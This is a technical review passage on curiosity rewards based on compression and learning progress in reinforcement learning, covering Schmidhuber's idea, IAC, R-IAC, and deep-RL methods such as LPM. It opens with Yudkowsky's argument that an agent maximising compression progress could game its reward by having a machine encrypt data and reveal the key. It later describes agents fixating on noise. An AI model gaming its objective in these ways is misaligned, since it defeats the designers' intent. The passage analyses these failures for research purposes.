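On 3 October 2009, Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live, and its reporter objected that finding the essence of things is only one part of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, raised a more specific problem in the discussion afterwards. He recalled the exchange in a 2016 talk, which his institute, MIRI, published as *AI Alignment*. He said Schmidhuber had proposed compression as the one goal that an AI needs, and he had answered that the way to maximize it is to build a machine that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

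Until the key arrives, the stream looks random and the agent has to store every bit. Afterwards, it can replace the stream with the key, the decryption program and a note that the original was all ones. The machine has to choose the key, because an agent that already knew it would have nothing to discover. Yudkowsky reports no reply from Schmidhuber.

Adding up Schmidhuber's formula over an agent's life shows why the objection is hard to escape. Apart from the size of the initial model, the total reward is

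bits that each observation cost when it arrived, added up − bits that the whole history costs at the end

An agent thus earns the most reward from data that take many bits to store when they arrive and few later. If its compressor stores whatever it cannot predict as raw data, its total reward can hardly exceed the number of bits received, and encrypted data can come close to that limit. A string of a million ones encrypted with a 256-bit key takes about a million bits to store on arrival and a few hundred or thousand once the agent has the key, so nearly every bit becomes reward. The agent can then repeat this with a new key. A million bits from an ordinary scene would earn it at most 250,000 bits of reward if it could predict half of them at once and a quarter were noise.

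Counting increases in encoded length as losses doesn't prevent this. The agent forgets nothing, and the formula never penalizes the arrival of new data, because it compares the old and new models on a history that already contains that data. The formula could penalize new data by subtracting the encoded length of the new history from that of the old one. The encrypted stream would then bring a loss of a million bits followed by a gain of about a million. But every other observation would bring a loss too, so the agent would do best to sit in the dark, where nothing new arrives.

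The agent also wouldn't learn from experience to leave the machine alone. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, for data drawn from two very general distributions, the chance of another breakthrough in compression falls exponentially with the length of the search since the last one. They conclude that, other things being equal, an agent should go where it made progress most recently. An agent that followed this advice might give up on its first encrypted stream. But once the machine had revealed a few keys, it would have a better recent record of progress than almost anything else in the agent's world.

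Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in 2009, which Looks reports and analyses. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a random number, the seed, into a longer sequence that looks random. Suppose the agent sees a sequence of 2n bits and then the n-bit seed that produced it. It can now describe the sequence in about n bits instead of 2n, and it can make the saving as large as it likes by choosing a larger n. Looks remarks that most people would find this very uninteresting.

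Whether the agent really gains depends on how it scores programs. An agent with unlimited time could try every possible seed until one reproduced the start of the sequence, so it would not need to be told the seed. The table gives Looks's estimates for n = 1,000, leaving out small constants.

| How the agent counts cost | Bits before it sees the seed | Bits afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
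| Length of the program, with unlimited time to search | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Length plus logarithm of the runtime | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Length, with no time to search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The middle row appears too favourable because Looks's figure of 1,010 seems to cover only the runtime. The searching program also has to store about 1,000 bits of the sequence to recognize the right seed. With both included, the total beforehand is about 2,000 and the reward about 1,000, so a runtime penalty gives no protection in this case. Looks reaches the same practical conclusion with a different argument, that compression progress is meant for agents with limited time, which can't search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds.

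To exploit encryption, an agent has to build or find a suitable machine and plan for a reward that comes only with the key. The AIBO on its play mat could not do this, because it chose only five numbers per action. MIRI uses the case to illustrate a general difficulty: designers check a goal against the behaviour they can imagine, while a more capable agent searches a larger set of possibilities. Schmidhuber, for example, had thought of science and art.

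Looks's weights would remove the reward for random-looking sequences themselves. But Yudkowsky warns that if designers forbid one unwanted strategy, a capable agent will probably find a similar one. For example, an agent rewarded for compressing images of faces could have a machine encrypt photographs of faces and then give the agent the key.

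## Why is progress hard to estimate when the world is noisy?

An agent observes only individual errors, not its true average error, and in a noisy world these errors vary widely whether or not it is learning. Learning progress is the difference between two averages of these errors, and chance alone can make that difference larger than most real improvements.

### A small difference between two noisy averages

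Suppose that in some place the outcome is a fixed value plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance s², and that the world model already predicts the fixed value perfectly. Nothing is left to learn, so the true progress is zero. Each squared error is then the square of the noise. Such squares average s² and have a variance of 2s⁴. If the agent compares two separate windows of W errors, the chance variation in its measured progress follows in three steps:

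1. The average of W errors has a variance of 2s⁴/W.
2. Variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4s⁴/W.
3. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 2s²/√W.

With s² = 0.25 and W = 50, the standard deviation is 0.5/7.07, or about 0.07. The average error in this place is 0.25, so chance often makes the error seem to rise or fall by more than a quarter of its average. Comparing two single errors is much noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with a single earlier model can be negative even when the model has learned, so they use a learned average of past errors instead.

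Suppose the agent must detect a true gain of 0.01 and counts a gain only if it is at least two standard deviations. Then 2 × 2s²/√W must be no more than 0.01, which gives √W = 100 and W = 10,000. Filling both windows takes 20,000 errors. At one action per second, the AIBO's pace on the play mat, this would take more than five and a half hours in a single region. Even then, the agent would miss the gain half the time, because half its measurements would fall below 0.01. Detecting a gain half as large takes windows four times as long.

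### What happens when only improvements count

Pure noise earns a reward if the program sets negative progress to zero, because chance rises in error then no longer cancel chance falls. For a Gaussian difference with standard deviation σ, the average of what remains is σ/√(2π). Substituting σ = 2s²/√W gives

average reward from pure noise = 2s²/√(2πW)

which is about 0.028 in the example. If the program rewards the absolute change instead, falls and rises both count and the average doubles to 0.056.

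Discarding negative values hardly changes the reward for real learning: a region with true progress of 0.071 would earn 0.077 on average. But it raises the average reward for noise from zero to more than a third of that. An agent could subtract the expected bias, but it would need to know how strong the noise is in each region.

Chartouny and colleagues argue that rewarding the absolute change sends an agent back to a task that has changed or that it is forgetting. This advantage may justify the larger bias.

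The calculation gives the size of this bias in cybertronai's three-region program, a small code demonstration of Schmidhuber's 1991 idea. The program discards negative progress and uses the same values as the example, with noise of variance 0.25 and windows of 50 errors. The easy region has no noise, so its reward is exactly zero once the model has memorized it, while the random region keeps earning about 0.028 per comparison. (cybertronai estimates 0.04, but that is the typical deviation of a single window's average.) The agent is more likely to choose a region with a higher reward, and over ten runs it averaged 1,601 visits to the random region and 1,177 to the easy one. In every run, the random region had at least 1,515 visits and the easy region had at most 1,263.

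The agent visited the learnable region most, but chance probably contributed to that too. The region presents 128 inputs in a fixed cycle, each with its own correct answer, and a window of 50 covers less than half the cycle. Two successive windows therefore test different inputs, some of which have larger errors. With the program's settings, this alone should produce differences of around 1.1 between windows early in a run, compared with a real improvement of about 0.15. cybertronai attributes the large swings in this region's reward to the agent's changing choices, but the fixed cycle looks like a bigger cause.

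### How long should the windows be?

If the error fell at a steady rate, longer windows would always be better, because the true difference between the averages would grow in proportion to the window length W while the chance variation shrank. But learning slows down, so a long window averages a period of fast learning with the slower period after it.

Suppose an agent compares two places. Both have noise of variance 0.25, but one also has a learnable error that starts at 0.25 and shrinks by 1% per visit. The agent visits both places until it has filled two windows in each, then picks the one with more measured progress.

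| Errors per window | Visits to each place | True fall between windows | Standard deviation due to chance | Probability of picking the learnable place | Learnable error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.023 | 0.27 | 53% | 82% |
| 50 | 100 | 0.077 | 0.11 | 73% | 37% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.100 | 0.07 | 88% | 14% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.084 | 0.04 | 96% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 86% | none |

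(The standard deviations are for the learnable place. The shorter windows have more than 2s²/√W because errors vary more while the model is still wrong.)

With windows of 10, the agent picks correctly about as often as it would by chance. With windows of 250, it nearly always picks correctly, but by then it has learned almost everything it could. Even longer windows make its choices both less accurate and later. The best window length depends on how fast the agent learns and how strong the noise is, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

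The two-standard-deviation test is stricter than an exploring agent needs. A wrong choice uses up a few visits, but the prediction errors from those visits help correct the estimate. An agent that picks correctly 73% of the time after 100 visits may do better than one that waits for certainty, although it will still spend a good part of its time on noise.

### Uneven noise, mixed regions and old estimates

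Chance variation grows in proportion to s². With windows of 50, a place with noise of variance 1 shows chance differences of about 0.28, four times those in the example. No single threshold works for both places, because one high enough for the noisier place would exclude nearly all real progress in the quieter one. Oudeyer and colleagues expected robots to meet this kind of noise everywhere, much of it non-Gaussian, so they rejected standard statistical methods for choosing experiments, which assume independent, normally distributed noise.

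Noise with occasional extreme values is especially misleading. Suppose one squared error of 10 occurs in a region where the recent and older windows each hold 50 errors. It raises the recent average by 0.2, so the region appears to get worse for 50 visits. The error then moves into the older window, and the region appears to improve by 0.2 for the next 50 visits.

Choosing the region with the highest measured progress adds another bias, even if the agent counts losses. With the example's values, the highest measured progress averages about 0.11 among ten regions of pure noise and about 0.18 among a hundred. Both figures exceed the true fall of 0.077 in the table for windows of the same length. The false lead disappears as new errors replace the old ones, but by then another region may lead by chance.

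Progress is harder to detect in a region that mixes learnable and unlearnable situations. Suppose a tenth of a region's situations are learnable and free of noise, and the rest are random with s² = 0.25. If the error in the learnable part falls by 0.1, the region's average error falls by only 0.01, and detecting that takes windows of roughly 10,000 errors. In a region containing only the learnable part, the fall would be detectable almost at once. But smaller regions receive fewer visits each, so their windows take longer to fill.

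Estimates also go out of date while the agent is elsewhere. Linke and colleagues advise trying every option from time to time. This wasted little time in their test problems, because every observation improved some prediction, but it wastes more of a robot's time. Suppose a robot keeps two windows of 50 errors for each of 20 regions, and spreads its random actions, which are 30% of the total, evenly among the regions. Renewing every window takes 2,000 random actions, so about 6,700 actions overall. At one action per second that is nearly two hours, and progress in some regions will have changed by then.

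### What IAC's overlapping windows do

IAC's two averages of 26 errors overlap, and the errors they share cancel. Its measure is therefore the sum of 15 old errors minus the sum of 15 new ones, divided by 26. The standard deviation due to chance is s²√60/26, or about 0.30s². With s² = 0.25, this is 0.074, compared with 0.098 for two separate windows of 26 errors.

The overlap makes the estimate look steadier than it is, because it reduces the measured progress even more than the noise. If the error falls by d per visit, separate windows show a fall of 26d, but IAC's show only 15d. However, IAC needs only 41 errors instead of 52. When the error falls steadily, IAC also separates progress from chance about 8% better than comparing two halves of the same 41 errors would, because the middle errors, which cancel, contain the least information about the trend.

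Even so, 41 errors are not many. In the worked example of an IAC region, the error fell by 0.01 per visit, or 0.4 over the 41 visits, and L was 0.15. With noise of variance 0.25, that L is only two standard deviations of the noise in L. A nearest-neighbour expert makes progress harder to detect, because the stored outcome it repeats is also noisy. In a random place, its squared errors are twice as large on average and vary twice as much, so the same progress is only one standard deviation.

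Much longer overlapping windows can work if the problem is slow enough. With fixed step sizes, only one setting succeeded for Linke and colleagues, and it averaged about 1,000 errors at points 100 apart. The reward was zero until the windows filled, so the agent chose evenly at first.

### R-IAC: limiting the damage from bad estimates

Baranes and Oudeyer (2009) revised IAC in *R-IAC* to make it more robust, after noticing two problems. If IAC split a region in which the robot was progressing evenly, one half would show slightly more progress, and the robot would then explore only that half. IAC also kept splitting regions and discarding the old ones, so the robot explored smaller and smaller areas.

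R-IAC measures progress by comparing the latest 25 errors in a region with the 25 before them, without overlap. It uses absolute errors instead of squared ones, so a single bad miss counts for less. These windows are short, and R-IAC does not make any one estimate much more accurate. Its four changes mostly reduce the harm that a wrong estimate can do:

- The robot chooses regions with probabilities that depend on their progress, instead of always taking the highest.
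- It keeps the old region after a split and goes on measuring progress there, so it can still choose the whole area.
- It splits a region where the difference in measured progress between the two sides is largest, instead of grouping similar outcomes.
- In a tenth of its actions, it chooses a region by progress and then tries the action in that region with the largest expected error.

The robot leaves this last group of actions out of its progress estimates because these deliberately difficult examples would make the region look worse than it is. Another 30% of its actions are random.

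The probability of choosing region n is

Pₙ = (LPₙ − lowest LP) / Σ(LPᵢ − lowest LP)

where LP is measured progress and the sum runs over all available regions. If four regions have progress of 0.10, 0.02, 0 and −0.02, the robot chooses them 67%, 22%, 11% and 0% of the time. The second and third regions keep supplying new errors, which they would not do if the robot always took the highest. But the rule is sensitive to a single bad value. If chance lowered the last region's progress to −0.50, the first three would get 37%, 32% and 31%, and the robot would almost lose its preference for the best one.

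The new splitting rule is meant to divide mixed regions into places where the robot is progressing and places where it is not. It can choose a poor cut, because the program tries many and keeps the one with the largest difference in progress, which in a noisy region may be due to chance. Baranes and Oudeyer expected some poor cuts, and relied on the retained regions and the probabilistic choice to make them less harmful.

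R-IAC was tested on two simulated robots. The first was an arm with two joints and a one-pixel camera. It was in a room with a chequered front wall, white noise on the ceiling and plain white on the other surfaces. The checks became finer from left to right, which made them harder to learn. In typical runs, R-IAC concentrated on the front wall and moved from coarse checks to fine ones. IAC avoided the noise but showed no clear preference for the front wall.

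The second robot had two arms, one with a camera. The camera could see the tip of the other arm, clouds that moved at random, or a blank wall. Over 100,000 actions, the R-IAC robot kept the arm's tip in or near the camera's view three times as often as the others. IAC was only slightly better than random choice both at predicting where the tip would appear and at using the learned model to move the arm to a target.

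Each comparison used 30 runs per method. In the first experiment, R-IAC's lead over IAC in prediction was larger than IAC's lead over random choice. Removing the retained regions made R-IAC worse, especially in the first half of a run. Baranes and Oudeyer did not test the other three changes separately, so it is unclear how much the new splitting rule or seeking large errors within a region contributed to the improvement. They also left tests on real robots with many joints to later work.

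### Progress in place of visit counts

In *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (2012), Lopes, Lang and colleagues estimated progress from every past outcome, not just a recent window. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how likely each action is to lead to each next state, then plans with these probabilities. With established methods, the agent decides where to explore by counting how often it has tried each action in each state. R-MAX, for example, treats a state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it m times, and plans as if every unknown pair gave the maximum reward. The Bayesian exploration bonus (BEB) adds β/(1 + n) to the reward for a pair tried n times.

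A visit count measures how much data the agent has, not whether its predictions are improving. To be safe, the required number of visits, m, must also be large enough for the worst case. Lopes and colleagues calculate that in a world with only 10 states and 5 actions, reasonable accuracy would require more than a million visits to each state-action pair.

They replaced the count with estimated progress, ζ. The loss for an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. To test the model on outcomes it has not learned from, they use leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one outcome at a time, fits the model to the rest and records the loss on the one it left out. CV is the average of these losses. The estimate is

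ζ̂ = CV(all outcomes except the last k) − CV(all outcomes)

with k = 10 in the experiments. Memorizing noise earns nothing, and much of the luck in older outcomes cancels because both averages include them.

Suppose an action leads to two next states equally often, and the model starts its count for each at one. After 20 balanced outcomes, the last ten have reduced the loss by 0.046. After 110, the last ten have reduced it by only 0.0009. Lopes and colleagues prove that their estimate of progress, ζ, shrinks on average in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of visits. They use ζ in two algorithms. The first is R-MAX with a threshold on ζ instead of on visits. The second adds a bonus of β/(1 + 1/√ζ), which under these conditions falls with n in the same way as BEB's bonus.

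Chance is still a problem when outcomes are uneven. If one next state has a probability of 90%, then at 100 outcomes the last ten improve the model by about 0.0006 on average, while chance moves ζ̂ by about 0.022. Lopes and colleagues therefore add a safety margin:

ζ = ζ̂ + α√ν

ν is the variance of the individual leave-one-out losses, and α sets the size of the margin. The margin keeps the agent from dismissing a pair because one estimate happened to be low. But ν, as the paper defines it, does not shrink as data accumulate. For the 90% transition, √ν stays near 0.66. An agent that followed the formula literally would keep giving random transitions a bonus after it had learned their probabilities, which is a mild form of the noisy-TV problem.

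Lopes and colleagues also prove that some threshold exists for which the modified R-MAX is efficient. With high probability, the number of steps on which its policy is clearly worse than the best one grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the world. They call this result a sanity check. The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where every visit helps on average, and it does not show how to find the threshold. But they designed their method for worlds where the rules change or some parts are too hard to learn.

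They tested both algorithms on a grid of 25 states with five actions and averaged the results over 20 runs. The shortest route to the goal passed through noisy states, but the best route went around them.

| Condition | R-MAX and BEB | Versions using progress |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prior knowledge for R-MAX and BEB | Found the best policy | Found it without that knowledge, in moderately more steps |
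| Wrong prior knowledge | Did not find it | Found it |
| One state on the best route changed after 900 steps | Did not adapt | Explored again and adapted |

The last result is puzzling because the model's losses rise when a transition changes, so ζ̂ should become negative and discourage exploration. The agent could still detect the change through the margin, since the losses also become more varied, or through the absolute value of ζ̂, which appears in one of the proofs but not in the definition. The timing is also puzzling. The grid has 125 state-action pairs, so 900 steps allow about seven visits per pair on average, but the formula needs more than ten.

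Details like these made the experiments hard to repeat. In *[∼Re] Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024) tried several interpretations of the original text and optimized the parameters for each. They reproduced the results only in part, which they attribute to information missing from the published protocol.

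## Does rewarding prediction progress work with deep networks?

Lopes and colleagues refit their model once for every stored outcome, which is easy with a table of counts but impractical with a neural network of millions of weights. Deep reinforcement learning uses such networks for the policy and usually for the world model too, so it started with rewards that needed less computation. From 2017 on, several groups tried to reward progress itself. Their agents did best in environments with a strong source of distracting noise, but when there was no such noise they often did worse than agents with simpler rewards.

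### Why prediction error came first

The world model has to predict the next observation in order to learn, so using its error as a reward takes almost no extra computation. The agent needs one number per step and no older model for comparison. Rewarding novelty can take nearly as little computation. In random network distillation (RND), one network learns to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and its error is large for unfamiliar observations. Rewarding progress, however, requires two measurements of the same kind of situation. IAC groups situations by splitting on one sensor channel at a time, which makes little sense when every pixel is a channel. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) wrote in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* that researchers had shown measures of change in prediction error only on low-dimensional inputs, and that these were difficult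 to scale to images.

Burda and colleagues chose prediction error for their study of 54 environments because it was easy to scale and parallelize. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Predicting features, which are shorter descriptions that another network computes from the image, worked much better. One successful kind, inverse-dynamics features, came from a network that learns to work out which action led from one image to the next. With these features and no access to the score, a curious agent outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suspected that this was partly because designers arrange games so that a player who seeks new things also scores.

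Inverse-dynamics features should also filter out noise that the agent can't influence, because such noise doesn't help to identify the agent's action. They didn't filter out the television in Burda and colleagues' maze, because the agent changed the channel itself, so the picture revealed something about its action. Most later tests copied this setup by giving the agent an action that produces noise.

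Ordinary games can contain such traps too. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues describe one in the Atari game Bank Heist in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021). An agent rewarded for prediction error kept driving in and out of a maze, which moved the banks to random places, and dropped dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car, but it explored less and less of the maze. Planning further ahead doesn't help an agent escape. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026) shows that a reward for surprise still favours keeping a random display running as the discount factor approaches one, even if the agent already knows the display's probabilities.

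### The gain in log-likelihood

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from the KL divergence between the true probabilities P and the model's. It splits into two parts:

D(P‖P_old) = D(P‖P_new) + E[log P_new(o′|o, a) − log P_old(o′|o, a)]

Here o′ is the observation that follows action a, and E is the average over what really happens. The left side is everything the old model still had to learn about this action. On the right, the first term is what the new model still has to learn, and the second is what the updates in between have taught it. The agent doesn't know P, so it can't calculate either divergence, but it can calculate the difference in the last term for each outcome it observes. The reward is

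r = log P_t(o′|o, a) − log P_{t−k}(o′|o, a)

where P_t is the current model and P_{t−k} the model k updates earlier. If the earlier model gave the outcome a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.4, the reward is log 2, or one bit. A fair coin that both models already know gives zero on every toss. The program calculates the reward before the model trains on the new data, so memorizing an outcome earns nothing.

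Achiam and Sastry compared this reward with plain surprise, −log P_t, on five simulated control tasks with rare rewards and four Atari games. Without an intrinsic reward, the median agent scored nothing on any control task. Surprise worked on all five, and progress with k = 1 worked on two of the four where they tried it. On MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the world model converged so early that the progress reward became exactly zero. In the game Freeway, 6 of 10 runs without an intrinsic reward found the game's reward, compared with 8 with progress and all 10 with surprise. Progress did best only in Bank Heist, where agents reached high scores almost 20% sooner than without an intrinsic reward, compared with 10% sooner for surprise.

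These tests favoured surprise because the control tasks were deterministic and the only randomness in the Atari games was that each action repeated for a random number of frames. Achiam and Sastry also argued that noise-seeking should start only once the model is nearly complete, by which time the agent may have found the task's reward.

### Rivals that estimate what is left to learn

A curious agent would rather know how much it can still learn than how much it has just learned. Pathak and colleagues estimate this by training five models of the same world, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

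r = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(o, a) − f̄(o, a)‖²

where f̄ is the mean prediction. In unfamiliar places the models guess differently. With enough data they should all converge, either on the right answer or, if the outcome is random, on its average, so the reward should vanish in both cases. It also does not depend on what happens next, so the agent can calculate it before acting. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), an agent uses this to practise on imagined sequences of actions inside its world model. In the maze with a television, Pathak and colleagues found that disagreement beat prediction error. A real robot arm trained to maximize disagreement touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions.

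In practice, noise can keep the models apart. Suppose a learner moves a fraction α of the way towards each random outcome. Its prediction never settles, and keeps varying around the average with variance

ασ²/(2 − α)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With α = 0.1, this is about 5% of σ². Models that learn from different samples therefore go on disagreeing, and disagree most where the noise is strongest.

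Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one network with two outputs, which predict the next image and the variance σ̂² of the error at each pixel. The reward subtracts the second from the error:

r = average over pixels of (error² − ησ̂²)

where η is a weight. In small grid worlds, an action that produced noise hardly affected this agent, whereas an agent rewarded for the whole error explored far less. RND also failed in Mario and Space Invaders when the agent could summon random pictures, because so many of them were new to it.

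The subtraction can also cancel errors that more training would have removed. The standard training loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error at that pixel, whatever its cause, so a variance estimate that adapts quickly will include those errors. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of reducible error from noise, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places.

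### A slowly moving copy

Achiam and Sastry's reward depends heavily on k. Two models one update apart may be almost identical, but going back k updates means storing k copies of the network. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, found more than three copies impractical. They keep one old copy and let it follow the current network slowly:

θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new

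Here θ stands for a network's weights and γ is 0.9995 (it is not the discount factor). The old copy is a weighted average of past networks, on average about 2,000 updates old, and takes up the memory of just one. The reward, called γ-Progress, is the old copy's error minus the current network's error on the same data:

r = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

Averaging also helps against noise. The jitter that keeps an ensemble's models different from one another adds to the current network's error but largely averages out in the slow copy. On pure noise, the slow copy should therefore predict slightly better than the current network, so the reward should be slightly negative.

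Kim and colleagues tested the reward on a robot that could turn but not leave the centre of a virtual room. Each quarter of the room contained plain spheres with one kind of behaviour. In the "mixture world", the spheres were motionless in one quarter, moved regularly in another, moved randomly in a third, and were "animate" in the fourth, where they might chase each other or play peekaboo with the robot. In the "noise world", three quarters were random and one was animate. They repeated the experiment with eight kinds of animate behaviour. In the table, a score of 2 means that the world model's final error was half as large as with random turning.

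| Reward | Score, mixture world | Score, noise world | Cases of fixation on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress over one update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The robot rewarded with γ-Progress soon concentrated on the animate spheres and stopped once it could predict them. The robot rewarded for progress over one update avoided fixation, but in seven of eight cases it gave the animate spheres hardly more attention than a robot turning at random. The models before and after a single update were too alike to give a useful signal.

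The size of the lead is uncertain because the standard errors are 3.57 and 5.29, and the published performance curves use only the best five of ten runs. The robot received the spheres' coordinates instead of images, and its designers specified which spheres influenced one another. So the experiment shows that a progress reward can work with deep networks in strong noise, but it doesn't test learning from pixels.

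### Learning Progress Monitoring

Citing Ten and colleagues' experiment with adults, Hou and colleagues proposed Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) in 2025. It needs no old copy, because a second network estimates what the previous version's error would have been. The dynamics model f predicts the next observation o′ from the current observation o and the action a. Its error ε is the logarithm of the squared error averaged over all pixels. The error model g receives the same o and a and predicts the log error that the previous version of f would make there on average. The reward is

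r = g(o, a) − ε(o′)

and the agent repeats these steps:

1. It acts and observes o′, and any extrinsic reward.
2. It calculates the current dynamics model's log error, ε.
3. It stores o, a and o′ in a large memory, and o, a and ε in a short queue that drops its oldest entries.
4. It calculates the intrinsic reward, which is zero until the queue is full, and adds it, multiplied by a weight β, to the extrinsic reward. Any reinforcement learning method can then improve the policy.
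5. Every N steps, f trains on the memory and g trains on the queue.

The time lag comes from step 5. When both networks train, the queue holds only errors that f made before this update, so g learns the errors of the old f, while the next ε comes from the new one. If the queue is longer than N, it also contains errors from even older versions of f, and g averages over them.

If g corresponds to an expected error of 0.40 and the new model's error is 0.30, the reward is log(0.40/0.30), or 0.29. If a television produces errors between 0.4 and 0.6 however long f trains, g learns the average log error, and the positive and negative rewards cancel out over time.

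LPM closely resembles Schmidhuber's 1991 system. When that system's confidence module keeps a running average, the reward is proportional to the expected error minus the latest one. LPM uses log errors instead, so chance swings in reward don't grow with the noise. Quadrupling the noise variance, for example, adds log 4 to both terms, which cancels out. But the reward then depends on proportional improvement. Reducing the error from 0.25 to 0.20 earns 0.22 where there is no noise and only 0.04 where noise adds 1 to both errors. Halving a tiny error also earns as much as halving a large one, so an agent can be rewarded for perfecting predictions that are already excellent.

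Images make some kinds of noise easier to handle. A frame of 160 × 120 pixels in three colours contains 57,600 values. If they all flicker independently, chance changes the frame's average squared error by only about 0.6%, so a single frame gives a far better estimate of the error than IAC's 26 readings of a few sensors. A random photograph lacks this advantage because its pixels vary together.

LPM may discourage the first visit to a new place. If g has been trained only on familiar rooms, it will probably predict a small error in a new one, where f's error is large. The reward is then negative until g has learned about the large errors and f has started to reduce them. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a robot with nearly the opposite reward, the logarithm of its current error divided by a slowly learned estimate of the expected error. This reward is highest when the robot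 unexpectedly fails to predict, and low where its error is always high.

### What the theorems prove

Hou and colleagues call their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that more information always brings more reward. Their theorem is weaker. It considers a set of possible models with prior probabilities, and defines the reward as the log error on some data, averaged over the prior, minus the log error of the best-fitting model. It proves that

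r ≥ (information gain)/c

for a positive constant c. It also proves that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero and, under a further condition, that the reverse holds.

Such a lower bound can give a larger reward to data that provide less information. Suppose three models are equally likely at first, and c = 1. One set of data fits two of the models equally well and makes the third e³⁰ times less likely than either of them. Another set fits one model and makes each of the other two e⁶ times less likely than that one.

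| Data | Information gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out one model | 0.41 | 10 |
| Rules out two models | 1.06 | 4 |

The second set tells the agent more and earns it less.

The theorem also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong everywhere, which is not true of a maze with a television in one room. The theorem compares models on the same data, as Schmidhuber's general rule does, whereas the algorithm compares earlier errors on earlier data with a new error on new data, as IAC does. Hou and colleagues' second theorem is meant to justify using an average instead of a single older model. It requires an older model that fits the data better than the new one, but they recommend choosing the best-fitting model as the new one, so no such older model exists.

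### LPM with and without noise

The simplest test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and involved no actions. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM gave similar rewards for both from the start, and both rewards reached zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps and gave unequal rewards until then.

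In a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, the agents received only intrinsic rewards. Hou and colleagues write that LPM explored most in all conditions, but according to their figure caption, EDT, a method that rewards distance from remembered states, explored most when there was no noise.

| Condition | Best method | Places visited |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | EDT | 1,276 |
| A wall showing random pixels | LPM | 1,434 |
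| An idle action that shows a random photograph | LPM | 1,340 |

The text also gives LPM an average of 1,347.6 places. If this average weights the three conditions equally, LPM visited about 1,269 places without noise, slightly fewer than EDT. LPM would then have the best average but not the best result in every condition.

LPM's disadvantage in environments without noise is clearer on MountainCar. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and showed random numbers.

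| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but without noise the ensemble covered nearly 15 points more than LPM. LPM's six-point lead with noise is not reliable, because its five runs varied by about 15 points. LPM may have done worse without noise because its model converged before the agent had been everywhere, which also caused Achiam and Sastry's failure on MountainCar. The method that subtracts predicted noise did badly even without noise, so its low score with noise is weak evidence against it.

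In three Atari games, each played with and without noise, agents also received the game's score as an extrinsic reward. LPM had the best score in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its scores by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised them by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored best in Space Invaders without noise lost its entire score when Hou and colleagues added noise. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has explored widely, as Bank Heist shows.

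Montezuma's Revenge is a harder game, in which a player needs a long series of correct moves to earn the first points. LPM scored within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. LPM's intrinsic reward had fallen almost to zero when the agent reached a new region, and then it rose sharply. This fits the formula if the error model quickly learned to predict the new errors and the dynamics model then reduced them.

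### Work in 2026

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards improvement in error over all the transitions an agent has visited, not just the latest one, which is closer to Schmidhuber's rule of testing on the whole history. Half the cells in its test world were random. A progress reward that compared the latest error with a single earlier one rewarded the agent for chance drops in error in the random half, and could do worse than random exploration. LPM's learned average is meant to prevent this. The strongest of the simpler methods was RND with the agent's position as input instead of the noisy picture, but late in training its agent still spent only 52.8% of its time in the predictable half.

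Agents can also cope with noise without measuring progress. *CIG* (2026) proposes a reward for information gain and tests it in mazes and puzzles where the agent can call up unlimited random pictures. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) bases its reward on learned features of how states follow one another in time. Its agent visited every state in a 256 × 256 grid that included a noisy region.

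## What changes when progress is measured on goals and tasks?

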